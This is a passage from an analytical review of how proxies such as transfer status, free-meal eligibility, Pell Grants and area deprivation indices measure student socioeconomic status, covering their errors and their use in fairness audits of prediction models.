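Many transfer students have never attended a community college. In Velasco and colleagues' data, 272,369 students (41% of all transfers) moved from one four-year college to another. They would all be in NAS, FaiREO's "low-income" group, although the argument about community colleges does not apply to them. An analyst can separate them if the university records each student's previous college.

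Keeping only graduates also changes this mix. Within four years of transferring, 52% of the students from community colleges had earned a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of those from other four-year colleges. At those rates, students from four-year colleges would make up about 32% of the transfer students who graduate.

The meaning of the transfer route also varies by state. At Minnesota's public four-year institutions, community-college transfers made up at least a quarter of Black entrants and of Hispanic entrants, but less than a quarter of low-income entrants. In Minnesota, the route may therefore indicate race more than income, yet FaiREO labels the group only by income.

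### Transfer and freshman entrants at the University of California

The University of California (UC) should be a favourable case for the proxy, because 91% of its new transfer students in fall 2025 came from California's community colleges. The first-generation share of new transfer students fell from 47% in fall 2021 (UC, *Accountability Report 2022*, 2022) to 43% in fall 2024 (UC, *Accountability Report 2025*, 2025) and 41% in fall 2025 (UC, *Accountability Report 2026*, 2026). The share among new freshmen was 35% in all three years, so the gap halved from 12 percentage points to 6.

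The gap in Pell Grant receipt did not shrink in the same way. Among students who graduated in 2022–23, 49% of community-college transfers had received a Pell Grant at some point, compared with 37% of freshman entrants. For 2024–25 graduates, the figures were 50% and 36%. These graduates entered several years before the students in the newest first-generation figures, so the Pell gap may yet narrow. For now, an analyst's conclusion about drift depends on which measure of disadvantage they choose.

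Most new students at UC are dependent, meaning that they are financially tied to their parents. Among these students, transfers and freshmen are almost the same on a third measure, parental income. In fall 2025, 32% of dependent transfer students had parents with incomes under $60,000, and 30% had parents with incomes of at least $180,000. For dependent freshmen in recent years, the corresponding ranges were 31–34% and 32–36%.

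Transfer students may receive Pell Grants more often than freshmen (50% against 36%) partly because 15% of new transfer students are financially independent of their parents, compared with about 1% of freshmen. Federal aid rules assess independent students on their own income, which is often low while they study. If every independent transfer student received a Pell Grant and the rest did so at the freshman rate, about 46% of transfer students would have one, so independence could account for up to two-thirds of the gap. Transfer status may therefore identify adults with low current incomes more than students who grew up in poor families, which matters to an analyst studying childhood disadvantage.

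Selecting students by graduation also has a different effect once they have arrived at UC. Of freshmen who entered in 2021, 74% graduated within four years, compared with 68% of those with Pell Grants. Of transfer students who entered in 2023, 67% graduated within two years, compared with 64% of those with Pell Grants. Keeping only students who finish on time would therefore remove a disproportionate number of low-income freshmen and slightly widen the difference between freshmen and transfer students. The direction of this bias depends on where students drop out, so an analyst has to check it at each university.

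### The ecological fallacy

Entry route is not a good label for individual students, even though the difference in Pell Grants at UC is fairly large. Drawing conclusions about individuals from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. This table shows the result of labelling every community-college transfer among UC's 2024–25 graduates "low-income" and every freshman entrant "not low-income". A label counts as correct if it matches whether the student received a Pell Grant, though that measure has errors too.

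| | Received a Pell Grant | No Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|
| **Community-college transfer, labelled low-income** | 9,071 | 8,986 |
| **Freshman entrant, labelled not low-income** | 16,388 | 29,184 |

The label's precision is 50%, so it is wrong for about half of the transfer students. Its sensitivity is 36%, because nearly two-thirds of the low-income students entered as freshmen.

The label based on entry route is correct for 38,255 of the 63,629 students (60.1%). Labelling nobody low-income would be correct for 38,170 (60.0%), so using entry route adds only 85 correct labels.

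First-generation status gives a similar result. In fall 2021, only 36% of UC's new first-generation students had entered as transfers, so a label based on entry route would have missed the other 64%. Newer figures are unlikely to change this result much. *UC admits record number of California students* (University of California, 2026) reports that 53% of domestic community-college transfers admitted for 2026 had low family incomes and 46% were first-generation.

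A university can use these averages when it changes its rules for transfer students, because it can reasonably expect the change to affect a group with a larger share of Pell recipients than its freshmen. It cannot tell from entry route whether a particular applicant needs a bursary.

The same problem can affect conclusions about outcomes. Lower grades among a university's transfer students than among its freshmen would not show that low-income students have lower grades, because the transfer students with low grades might be the better-off ones. They might also be struggling because they lost credits or had to adjust to a new campus. To test whether income is related to grades, the analyst needs both measures for the same students.

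### Part-time enrolment

Part-time enrolment is plausibly connected with low income, because students who need to earn money may have less time for courses. But students may also study part-time because of illness or childcare, or because they have a well-paid job and are taking one evening course.

Enrolment status can contradict the AP proxy. A student who arrived with 30 AP credits may need only two courses in the final semester and register part-time. Their credits would mark them as high-income and their enrolment status as low-income. Using first-semester status would avoid this case but miss students who later cut their courses to work more.

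In fall 2024, 40.1% of US students who moved to a new institution enrolled there part-time, according to the Postsecondary National Policy Institute's *Transfer Students in Higher Education*. That figure includes students who moved to two-year colleges. FaiREO's restriction to full-time students may therefore have removed many transfer students.

Age makes the connection with income harder to interpret. The same institute reports that 23% of people who applied to transfer through the Common App in 2024–25 were at least 23 years old, had military ties or were parents, and that these applicants disproportionately lived in lower-income postcodes. Such circumstances can make full-time study difficult and can also affect a student's results directly. In Velasco and colleagues' data, 43% of community-college transfers aged 25 or older completed a bachelor's degree within four years, compared with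 52% of all community-college transfers. If part-time students are older on average, a difference in their graduation rates could come from age, income or both.

Part-time study delays graduation because students who take fewer courses per semester need more semesters. A study that uses enrolment status as a proxy for income and on-time graduation as its outcome would therefore find a graduation gap even if all the students had the same income. The National Postsecondary Student Aid Study, a US federal survey, records students' income, age, employment and enrolment status. Analysts could use it to check whether part-time students are poorer than full-time students of the same age who work similar hours. If they are not, enrolment status adds little information about income beyond age and working hours.

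### Evidence that would validate the proxy at one university

National figures cannot show whether a proxy works at a particular university, because admissions, credit rules and nearby colleges differ. The most useful evidence would be a table showing family income by proxy group for the university's own students. The financial-aid office could produce it without giving the analyst any names. For each entry year, the office would need to count only how many students in each of the HS, HSAP and NAS groups were low-income and how many were not.

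The table should cover all students who entered, including those who later left or studied part-time. If the analyst's dataset contains only graduates, a second table limited to graduates would show how much excluding the other students changes the groups. Separate counts for AP credits, dual enrolment and each type of previous college would show which part of the proxy indicates income.

The sample also has to be large enough. FaiREO's fall 2014 data had about 11 students in NAS. If 5 of them were low-income, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 17% to 77%, too wide to tell whether low-income students were a small minority or a large majority of the group. With 500 students and the same share, the interval would be about 41% to 50%. Pooling many years of data would help a small department, but the analyst would have to check for drift over those years.

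For a fairness audit, the aid office would also need to split the counts by outcome, such as whether each student graduated or received a particular recommendation. This would show whether the proxy mislabels successful students more often than others, which an overall accuracy figure cannot show.

Finally, the analyst should compare the proxy with the simplest alternative, giving every student the more common label. In the UC example, the proxy does only slightly better than this. With results like these, an analyst could still report differences between transfer and freshman entrants, but should call the groups by those names and not "low-income" and "high-income".

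## Using free-meal and student-grant records

Eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals and receipt of a Pell Grant both depend on family income by rule, unlike transfer credits and entry route. Researchers often treat these records as the truth when they check other proxies, as in the comparison of entry routes at the University of California, which used Pell receipt. But the programmes exist to feed or fund students, and governments change the rules for reasons unrelated to measurement.

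### How pupils become eligible for free meals

Pupils qualify for free meals if their household income is at or below 130% of the federal poverty line, which rises with household size, and for reduced-price meals if it is between 130% and 185%. The US Department of Agriculture updates the income limits every year, most recently in *Child Nutrition Programs* (2026). For a household of four in 2026–27, the limits are $3,575 a month for free meals and $5,088 a month for reduced-price meals (about $42,900 and $61,100 a year), according to EdNC (2026), an education news site in North Carolina.

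A pupil can enter the records in three ways:

- **Application.** Parents report their household's size and current income on a form. Districts check very few of these forms. Fazlul, Koedel and Parsons (2021), in *Free and reduced-price meal eligibility does not measure student poverty*, note that the 2017 federal manual prohibited districts from checking more than 3% of applications without special cause.
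- **Automatic certification** (officially "direct certification"). The state matches school rolls to its lists of families on benefits such as SNAP, the federal food benefit, and in many states Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Children who are homeless, migrant or in foster care also qualify. Parents fill in no form.
- **Whole-school eligibility** (officially the "Community Eligibility Provision"). A school with enough automatically certified pupils can give free meals to everyone and stop collecting applications. The minimum share was 40% when the scheme began nationwide in 2014, and the department lowered it to 25% in 2023.

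"Eligible" in a school file can mean that a parent reported a low income, that the family receives benefits, or only that the pupil attends a certain school. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, estimates that 24.6 million public-school pupils, half of all those enrolled, qualified individually in 2024–25.

### Comparing meal records with tax returns

Domina, Brummet and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing more than poverty*, linked the school records of eighth-graders in one California district to their households' federal tax returns for 2008–09 to 2013–14. They found an income for 87% of the pupils. The rest were more likely to receive free lunches and have low test scores, so the study underrepresents the poorest families.

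The researchers divided each household's income by the poverty line for its size and measured how much of the variation in this ratio the three meal categories (free, reduced-price and neither) explained. The school's own categories explained 28%. The figure rose to 51% when the researchers used tax income to sort the same pupils into these categories, because some pupils' recorded category did not match their tax income. Even perfect sorting would therefore miss about half of the variation, because it puts a family just above the limit in the same category as a rich one.

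Mismatches between enrolment and income occurred in both directions. About 13% of pupils outside the programme had household incomes below 185% of the poverty line, the cutoff for reduced-price meals. Among pupils receiving free lunches, 26% were below the poverty line, while 35% had incomes more than twice the line. Domina and colleagues found similar results among about 350,000 eighth-graders in Oregon.

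A pupil's meal status can be correct even when it doesn't match the family's tax return. The application asks about the past month's income, the tax return covers a year, and a pupil who qualifies in September keeps the meals until summer. A parent who was out of work when school began could honestly qualify and still report a comfortable annual income. In *A Poor Proxy for Poverty*, an early analysis of the California data, Domina, Penner and colleagues (2017) found that nearly 80% of the recipients who seemed ineligible had qualified at some point in their schooling. They also found that White pupils with qualifying incomes were especially likely not to be enrolled for the meals. An analyst who uses meal status to compare poor pupils by race would therefore miss a larger share of the White pupils.

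### More pupils than the income limits allow

Fazlul and his co-authors had no data on individual incomes, so they used school-level data from Missouri for 2016 and 2017. They compared each school's share of free-meal pupils with two outside estimates of the share below 130% of the poverty line. One was the share the state had certified automatically, and the other was based on the incomes of households near the school. The two estimates rely on very different assumptions but agreed closely on average, so it is unlikely that both were badly wrong.

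The free-meal figures were 37% to 51% higher than these estimates implied, and the figures for free and reduced-price meals combined were about 40% higher. If a count is 40% too high, at most 71% of the labelled pupils can be below the income limit, even if the label misses nobody. *A Poor Poverty Measure* (Fazlul, Koedel and Parsons, 2023) attributes only part of the excess to whole-school eligibility: 15 percentage points for free meals and 9 for the combined figure.

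The authors suggest that incentives explain much of the rest. Parents save money by enrolling, districts can gain funding, and a family that fails an income check loses the meals but faces no other penalty. This explanation is plausible, but the authors did not test it.

The average excess across 27 other states was similar, but the excess varied greatly from state to state. If one school's share of poor pupils was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its free-meal share was typically 17.5 points higher in Rhode Island but only 5 points higher in Arkansas. Fazlul and colleagues think reporting errors in the federal data may explain some of this range. Whatever the cause, a researcher who pools data from several states cannot assume that "eligible" means the same thing in each.

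The excess can also grow over time. Lafortune, Ugo and Guinan (2024), in *Funding Student Need*, found that poverty in California fell over a decade while meal enrolment rose slightly. The share of pupils enrolled used to match the share of children in families with incomes up to about 300% of the poverty line. In recent years, the matching cutoff has been closer to 400%, or $124,800 for a family of four. This comparison uses only totals, so it does not show that families earning $120,000 are enrolling.

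### Does it matter, if meal status predicts attainment?

In the California tax data, meal status explained about 10% of the variation in English scores, while categories based on tax income explained about 8%. Pupils on free lunches scored 22 points lower than pupils outside the programme, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Among pupils with the same household income, the gap was still about 20 points. Meal status therefore seems to capture some disadvantage that a year's income does not.

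One possible explanation is unstable income. Domina told K-12 Dive, an education news site, that families can stay in the programme after their income recovers, so the record may reflect the harm done by a period of low income. Another possible explanation is that school staff encourage families to apply when they see that a child is in need.

If the second explanation is right and teachers notice need partly through poor schoolwork, low attainment makes a pupil more likely to get the label, and the gap in scores between labelled and unlabelled pupils will overstate the effect of low income. This outcome-related error would also make the proxy look better in a test of how well it predicts scores. Much of the extra predictive power also comes from characteristics that schools already record. When the researchers accounted for race, birthplace and language status, the 20-point difference shrank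 to 8.

The advantage may also be limited to test scores. Lafortune and colleagues found that broader socioeconomic measures were more closely related than meal status to graduation, absence and completion of the courses required for admission to California's public universities.

Inflated free-meal shares may fully explain a seemingly contrary result that Fazlul and colleagues reported for Missouri schools. Average maths scores were 0.011 standard deviations lower for each extra percentage point in the free-meal share, compared with 0.017 for the automatically certified share. If free-meal shares are inflated by 40% to 50%, each point represents less poverty, and dividing 0.017 by 1.4 or 1.5 gives 0.011 to 0.012, close to the free-meal figure.

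Researchers can reasonably use meal status to control for disadvantage in general, but it is a poor basis for claims about income, such as "pupils from families below 185% of the poverty line score 0.3 standard deviations lower".

### Counting years of eligibility

A single year's meal status does not distinguish a family that was briefly poor from one that has been poor for a decade. Michelmore and Dynarski, in *The Gap within the Gap* (2017), separated these groups by counting the years each pupil had been eligible. Half of Michigan's eighth-graders were eligible at the time, but only 14% had been eligible in every grade since kindergarten. Those pupils scored 0.94 standard deviations below pupils who had never been eligible, and 0.23 below those who had been eligible in some years.

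Pupils with more years of eligibility had lower scores. Almost the same pattern appeared in their third-grade scores, before the later years had happened. The count therefore seems to predict scores mainly because it indicates how poor a family is, rather than because each extra year of poverty does further damage. Survey data supported this, since children who would spend more years eligible had lower household incomes to begin with.

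The measure needs only several years of existing records for each pupil. An analyst has to decide how to treat pupils who arrive from another state or a private school, since a pupil with two recorded years cannot score more than two. One solution is to use the share of recorded years, though a share based on two years is much less reliable than one based on nine.

Whole-school eligibility is a more serious problem. A child who attends a participating school from kindergarten to fifth grade is recorded as eligible for all six years, whatever the family earns. Koedel and Parsons (2020), in *The Effect of the Community Eligibility Provision*, expected this to make the number of eligible years less informative, but had too few years of data to test it.

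### What whole-school eligibility does to the data

Koedel and Parsons measured its effect on single-year records. They took Missouri data from 2012 to 2014, before any school there had joined, and recoded every pupil as eligible in the schools that joined in 2015. The pupils, schools and test scores stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the recoding.

The recoding barely changed the pupil-level results. It affected 13% of schools but raised the share of pupils labelled eligible only from 51.2% to 52.9%, because about 79% of pupils in schools that could join were already eligible. The maths gap between eligible pupils and a fixed comparison group fell from 0.791 to 0.782 standard deviations. Even when the researchers recoded every school that was allowed to join, the gap shrank by only 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations.

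School-level results changed much more. When every qualifying school was recoded, the maths gap between schools with at least 90% of pupils eligible and schools with under 25% fell by about 0.4 standard deviations, because schools that were less poor had moved into the top band. Recoding therefore distorts results far more for a researcher who measures a school's poverty by its share of eligible pupils than for one who uses each pupil's own status.

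The fixed comparison group was necessary because an ordinary comparison can mislead. Suppose a district has 1,000 pupils in two schools, and School A, where 320 of 400 pupils are eligible, adopts whole-school eligibility. In both schools, 40% of eligible pupils pass a test. Among the other pupils, 55% pass in School A and 70% pass in School B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils labelled eligible | 470 | 550 |
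| Their pass rate | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Pupils not labelled eligible | 530 | 450 |
| Their pass rate | 67.7% | 70.0% |

Both groups seem to have improved because the 80 relabelled pupils did worse than the group they left and better than the group they joined. No pupil's result has changed, and the district's overall pass rate is still 54.7%. The gap between the groups has hardly changed, so an analyst who tracked only the gap would not notice the recoding.

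The reassuring result for individual pupils may also be out of date, because it depended on the old 40% minimum, which limited the scheme to schools where most pupils were eligible anyway. Cai (2026), in *When Free Lunch Is No Longer a Proxy for Student Poverty*, reports that about 72% of pupils were eligible in the districts that had joined by 2013, compared with 48% in those that first joined in 2023. When a school with 48% eligible joins, more than half of its pupils are newly recorded as eligible.

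#### The applications that stop arriving

Cai compared districts that joined the scheme earlier with those that joined later. Joining was associated with a drop of 7.6 percentage points in the share of pupils with a successful meal application, from an average of about 28%. There were some signs that applications had begun to fall before districts joined, so the scheme may not be responsible for the whole drop.

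Far fewer pupils disappeared from the official counts. In 16 states that consistently reported how many pupils had qualifying incomes, the share of such pupils fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Cai concludes that automatic certification picked up most of the children whose parents had stopped applying.

States have filled the remaining gap in different ways, and an analyst needs to know which method produced the data. Some states send families a separate income form, some keep using old figures, and some multiply the number of automatically certified pupils by a fixed factor, usually 1.6. The form's weakness is that families already getting free meals gain little by returning it. In states that used such forms, state funding fell by about $1,045 per pupil after districts joined, which Cai attributes to an undercount of poor pupils. She found no statistically detectable loss in states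 that relied on automatic certification.

Federal data files vary in the same way. Before the scheme, no school in the data was listed as exactly 100% eligible. Koedel and Parsons found that by 2015–16, eleven states listed at least 5% of their schools as exactly 100% eligible, while Massachusetts had no figures for any school.

### Automatic certification as a replacement

The Data Quality Campaign's *Toward a Better Measure* (2022) presents automatic certification as an alternative to the older meal data, and good evidence supports its use at school level. *Measuring School Economic Disadvantage*, a study led by Michelle Spiegel, linked Oregon pupils to tax records and found that automatic certification was the best of the widely available measures. The study covered 1,060 schools from 2009–10 to 2016–17, according to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank.

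The main advantage of using benefit enrolment to identify poor pupils is that benefit agencies check incomes, which school districts rarely do. However, it misses poor families who do not claim benefits. When the Grants Pass district in Oregon adopted whole-school eligibility, some of its schools had fewer pupils in benefit programmes than expected. An official told K-12 Dive that this was because some families avoid "anything they perceive as governmental". Immigrant families may also be wary of claiming.

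The label's meaning also depends on the state. In Missouri it corresponds to 130% of the poverty line, but some states give SNAP to families with incomes up to 200%. Fazlul and colleagues warn that policymakers can change who qualifies for automatic certification at any time without considering the effect on education statistics, as they could with the older meal data.

In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act narrowed the benefits that qualify pupils for free meals but left the rules for certifying pupils unchanged. It extended SNAP's work requirements to adults up to the age of 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, and it removed refugees and people granted asylum from the programme until they become permanent residents. It also introduced Medicaid work requirements for many adults without disabilities, which states must apply by January 2027, but exempted parents of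 children aged 13 or under.

The direct effect on pupils should be smaller than these changes suggest. A parent who fails the SNAP work test loses their own part of the benefit, but the child's part continues, and one recipient in a household is enough to certify all its children. The Medicaid work requirement does not apply to children. Pupils lose certification when the whole household leaves a programme, either because nobody in it still qualifies or because the parents give up on the paperwork. Such losses are most likely among refugee families and pupils aged 14 and over. If certification falls in high schools but not in elementary schools from 2026 onwards, the new rules are a more likely cause than a rise in parents' incomes.

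A fall in certification could also push some schools below the 25% minimum for whole-school eligibility. They would then have to collect applications again, and their recorded share of eligible pupils would drop from 100% even though the pupils' circumstances had not changed. Schools join for four years at a time, so this effect could appear well after the benefit rules changed.

### Pell Grants

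The Pell Grant serves as a similar proxy in college data. To get one, a student must apply through the FAFSA, the federal student aid form, and must normally be an undergraduate without a bachelor's degree. For dependent students, the form uses the parents' income from two years earlier. Since 2024–25, family income alone can guarantee a full or a minimum grant, with limits that again depend on the poverty line. This table shows the limits for a dependent student in a family of four, using the 2024 poverty line of $31,200.

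| | Full grant guaranteed up to | Minimum grant guaranteed up to |
|---|---|---|
| Two parents | $54,600 (175% of the line) | $85,800 (275%) |
| One parent | $70,200 (225%) | $101,400 (325%) |

"Pell recipient" therefore covers a wide range of incomes, including two-parent families earning slightly more than the median US household, which had about $84,000 in 2024. That is well above the limit for reduced-price meals, which was $57,720 for a family of four at the same poverty line. A student whose parents earn $75,000 could count as "not low-income" throughout school and "low-income" at college without any change in the family's finances. If the college's file includes the size of each grant, an analyst can separate out students on the full grant, who are closer to the usual meaning of "low-income". However, part-time students receive smaller grants at the same income, so grant size alone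 can misclassify them.

Pell status also depends on more than income, because the aid formula includes savings and investments. An analyst should separate independent students, whose grants depend on their own incomes.

#### Students whom the record misses

Some low-income students never fill in the form. They may not know about the grant or may assume that they earn too much, or their parents may refuse to provide their details. International students and undocumented students, including those with temporary protection under the DACA programme, cannot receive the grant whatever their income. A US citizen with undocumented parents can get a grant, but the family may be afraid to give the government its details.

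Low-income students missing from these records look the same in the data as students from rich families. Suppose 400 of a college's 1,000 students have incomes low enough for a Pell Grant, but 80 of them never apply. The graduation rate is 60% for the 320 recipients, 40% for the 80 who didn't apply, and 75% for the better-off students. The true graduation gap between low-income students and the others is 19 percentage points (56% against 75%). The gap between Pell recipients and everyone else is only 11 points (60% against 71%), because the 80 who didn't apply are counted with the better-off students and lower that group's graduation rate.

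If a college can tell who submitted the form, it should keep non-applicants as a separate category. Many of them will be well-off students who knew they would not qualify, so the category is mixed, but separating it keeps non-applicants out of the other two categories. Citizenship status would help divide it further, if the analyst is allowed to use it.

Receiving the grant may itself help a student stay in college, so comparing recipients with other students may understate the disadvantage of a low income. The same applies to free meals.

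#### How the new aid form moved the threshold

Before 2024–25, the grant had no income limits like those in the table. The government calculated how much each family could be expected to pay, and gave the student a grant if that amount was below a cutoff. It divided the parents' part of the amount by the number of their children in college. The new formula does not, so a family with twins in college can now receive less than before. Many other families now qualify for the first time.

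The new form also opened about three months late, and technical faults kept many students from completing it, particularly those whose parents had no Social Security number. A comparison of 2023–24 with 2024–25 therefore combines the effects of a more generous rule, which raised the number of recipients, and a faulty form, which lowered it.

Further changes took effect in July 2026 under the same law that narrowed SNAP. Students with large family assets can no longer get the minimum grant just because their income is low, and grants became available for job-training courses as short as eight weeks. A community college with many such courses could report more Pell recipients without enrolling more low-income students in its degree programmes. Counting only degree students would keep its figures comparable.

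### When the rule changes during the study

An analyst should first list which rule applied to each school or college in each year. A sudden jump to 100% eligibility or a run of missing values often marks the year a school changed rules, but a switch to a separate income form may not show up in the data. The state education department or the college's aid office can supply the dates.

The most informative check, which Koedel and Parsons used in Missouri, is to apply the new rule to data from before the change and repeat the analysis. In the two-school example above, this would show that the new coding alone raises the pass rate of eligible pupils by 2.2 points. If their actual pass rate rises by 3 points after the change, most of that rise probably comes from the coding.

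College aid offices can similarly estimate which earlier students would have met the new income limits for Pell Grants, because older aid forms already recorded parents' income, marital status and household size. An analyst can then follow the group of students who qualify under both rules across the change. The estimate will not be exact, because the new form also counts household members differently.

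For a school study that covers only a few years, the analyst can keep using each school's last figure from before the change, as Fazlul and colleagues did when they applied 2014 figures to 2016 and 2017. These figures become less accurate as neighbourhoods change, and the analyst cannot use them to classify individual pupils who enrolled later. For a longer series, the analyst can use automatic certification if the state recorded it both before and after the change and the benefit rules stayed the same.

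If none of this is possible, the analyst should treat the periods before and after the change as two separate studies. Comparisons between pupils within each period may still be useful, but plotting both periods as one continuous line could make a change in definition look like a trend in poverty.

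## Using neighbourhood, school and parental education

When a dataset has no meal or grant record, it often has a home address, the name of a school or an answer about parents' education. Address and school describe the people around a student, so using them to label an individual risks the ecological fallacy. Parental education describes the student's own family, but it captures a different part of SES from income, and colleges disagree on how to turn it into a label.

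### From a postcode to a deprivation score

An analyst attaches an area measure by finding the small area that contains a student's postcode and copying that area's published score onto the student's record. In England the usual score is the Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD), which combines local data on income, employment, health, education, crime, housing and living environment for areas of about 650 households. Analysts usually rank the areas and divide them into tenths or fifths. In the United States the score is more often a median income or poverty rate. The College Board, for example, uses figures for census tracts.

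Student records and neighbourhood data do not always use the same geographic boundaries. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Calculus Gradient*, had home ZIP codes for 99.96% of 68,558 students at the University of Texas at San Antonio, but the neighbourhood data came by census tract. Each ZIP area therefore received the population-weighted average of its tracts. A student in a poor tract that shares a ZIP area with a rich one gets a score between the two.

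The Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD), a public dataset that researchers use to test prediction software, contains a deprivation band of this kind. *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, 2017) defines it as the IMD band of the place where the student lived during the course. This may be a poor guide to the student's childhood circumstances. The Open University teaches at a distance and requires no earlier qualifications, and almost a third of the OULAD students in one test sample were over 35 (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Accuracy Is Not Enough*). For most of them, the band probably describes a neighbourhood they moved to as adults.

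Before release, the university also made the bands coarser and removed records with unusual combinations of traits such as area, age, region and disability, which cut the file from 38,239 students to 32,593.

*ouladFormat R package* (2025), a guide to preparing the data, gives the example of a researcher who uses this band to show a gap in achievement between "low-income and high-income backgrounds". Students who failed or withdrew came from deprived areas more often than others, but drawing a conclusion about income from this requires knowing how many poor people live in poor areas.

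### How many poor children live outside poor areas

Jerrim (2021), in *Measuring Disadvantage*, compared area measures with family income for 7,439 children in England. Their parents had reported family income to the Millennium Cohort Study six times between the ages of nine months and 14 years. Jerrim counted the fifth of children with the lowest long-run income as poor and found the cut-off on each measure that best limited both the number of poor children missed and the number of other children wrongly classed as poor.

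| Measure | Unit it describes | Poor children missed | Other children flagged | Flagged children who are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acorn | About 15 households | 24% | 31% | 38% |
| Output Area Classification | About 125 households | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| IMD | About 650 households | 27% | 30% | 38% |
| POLAR | About 7,500 people | 39% | 48% | 24% |
| TUNDRA | About 7,500 people | 52% | 42% | 22% |
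| Share of school years eligible for free meals | The child | 26% | 20% | 48% |
| Family income in a single year | The family | 14% | 21% | 51% |

The last column gives the precision of each measure, roughly calculated from the two columns before it. Jerrim's brief sometimes describes the fourth column as the share of flagged children who are not poor, but that would not fit the brief's other figures.

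The IMD missed the 27% of poor children who lived outside the most deprived third of areas. It wrongly flagged an even larger number of children. Only a fifth of all children were poor, so about 62% of those flagged were not poor, though some of them were probably just above the line.

Using smaller areas made little difference. The Output Area Classification, a free grouping of neighbourhoods by census data, missed the same share of poor children as the IMD, although its areas are about a fifth the size. Acorn, a commercial classification, did slightly better, which may be because it covers very small areas or because it also uses data on house sales, rents and benefit claims.

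The errors also varied between groups. Among children with the same IMD score, those from ethnic minorities, from single-parent families, in rented homes or in London were more likely to be poor than other children. An analyst who assumes that White and minority students in the same IMD band have similar incomes will therefore be comparing groups with different poverty rates. Free-meal records had less of this bias, particularly for renters and single-parent families.

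The IMD was fairly accurate for describing poor children as a group. Among poor children, 34% gained five good grades in GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16, compared with 37% of children in the most deprived fifth of areas. The figure for free-meal pupils was only 26%, so free-meal status exaggerated how badly poor children did. But many children in the most deprived areas were not poor, so using the IMD to identify poor children would still select many of the wrong ones. Those children's results must have been fairly low too, perhaps because the areas also differed in their schools or in parents' education.

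### The dispute over university access measures

Many British universities make lower grade offers to applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds. In 2021 they did not normally have verified data on free school meals when they chose applicants, so they relied heavily on postcodes. Of 25 highly selective universities with available data for 2017, 16 used POLAR, which ranks areas by the share of young people who enter higher education. The regulator, the Office for Students, used POLAR to monitor universities' progress, which gave universities a reason to use it in admissions too.

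By definition, POLAR identifies places from which few people go to university, so a university can reasonably use it to choose areas for school visits. It works badly for choosing individuals, because only 24% of the children it flags are poor, compared with 20% of children picked at random. Its bias against ethnic-minority applicants and Londoners was especially large, as one would expect if many poor families in those groups send their children to university.

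TUNDRA tries to correct a fault in POLAR by tracking only state-school pupils, because in some areas high entry rates among private-school pupils hide low rates among state-school pupils. But it missed more poor children than POLAR did. Jerrim concluded that universities should use neither measure for individual offers, and recommended the number of years a pupil has been eligible for free school meals. Until that data becomes available, Jerrim recommended Acorn, then the IMD.

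Those alternatives also have drawbacks. Universities must pay for Acorn, and its owner does not publish the full method. Applicants can manipulate any postcode measure by giving a relative's address. IMD scores are not comparable between the four countries of the UK, which also matters for OULAD, whose regions include Scotland and Wales.

### Area deprivation in a fairness audit

Dang and colleagues audited four models that predict whether a student will get the next answer right. Their main measure, ABROCA, is the area between two groups' ROC curves, which show how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero when the model does this equally well for both groups. Data from Eedi, a mathematics platform, include some pupils' own eligibility for free meals or related school funding. On these data, every model was less accurate for disadvantaged pupils, with an ABROCA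 of 0.018 to 0.023. On OULAD, they found no detectable difference by area deprivation (0.004 to 0.005).

The area labels may have hidden a real difference in OULAD, or there may have been none. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Each OULAD student supplied only 7 or 8 predictions, compared with well over 100 for each Eedi pupil. The OULAD test also compared students from the most deprived areas with those from the middle band, which makes a difference harder to find than it would be in a comparison with students from the least deprived areas.

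The OULAD result also depended on the definition of success. The researchers had counted a score of at least 70 as correct. When they used the official pass mark of 40, all four models showed a statistically significant difference by area deprivation (0.032 to 0.039). About 96% of submissions passed at that mark, so the comparison was based on few failures.

### School poverty and school neighbourhood

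Analysts can use a school's name to look up its poverty rate, usually from free-meal records, or the deprivation of its neighbourhood. The school's neighbourhood is a weaker guide to pupils' socioeconomic status than their home areas, because pupils travel in from elsewhere. For example, a selective school in a poor district may have mostly well-off pupils. *Should we adjust for pupil background in school value-added models?* (2018), which covers 502,851 pupils in England, records the deprivation of each pupil's home postcode separately from that of the school's neighbourhood.

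School names are also harder to match than postcodes. Gutiérrez compared the names in the university's records with a federal list of schools, looking only at schools in the same city and ZIP code, and then attached the child poverty rate of each school's district. The procedure matched 49,099 of 61,954 students (79%). Most of the others had attended school outside Texas or at a private school, but the procedure could not identify the schools of 2,749 students. These students received Pell Grants more often than the matched students, although the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, dropping them would remove some of the poorest students from the analysis. Nobody has measured how often the procedure chose the wrong school from several with similar names.

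Even when students are matched to the correct district, that district contains both poor and non-poor children. Child poverty in the San Antonio area ranged from 7% in the Alamo Heights district to 39% in Edgewood. Labelling every student from Edgewood "poor" would be wrong for about 61% of them, and probably for more if the district's university entrants are better off than its other children.

### Groups built from a school's own results

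A school's past results are the least direct of these proxies. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, used them for ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform whose data have no validated protected attribute. They put a school in the higher group if its students' average success was above the median, and say this is "not a social attribute". They repeated the work on Eedi, using pupils' recorded disadvantage, and on OULAD, treating students from the 30% most deprived areas as the disadvantaged group.

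The study examined a common fairness remedy, removing information about group membership from a model. The researchers fitted a model that predicts each student's next state from the current one, which includes the student's recent share of correct answers or average score. They then found the direction in the model's data that separated the two groups, removed it along with a few related directions, and compared the predicted gap between the groups with the real one.

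| Dataset | Groups compared | Real gap (percentage points) | Gap predicted by original model | Gap predicted after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Schools with higher and lower results | 5.7 | 5.2 | About 0 |
| Eedi | Disadvantaged pupils and others | 8.5 | 8.0 | About 0 |
| OULAD | Students from deprived areas and others | 4.8 | 4.7 | About 0 |

The remedy made the gap vanish from the forecast while the students' results stayed as unequal as before. It also made the predictions much worse. For the best possible model, the smallest increase in squared error from removing the average gap is:

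extra error = *p*₀*p*₁Δ² / *R*²

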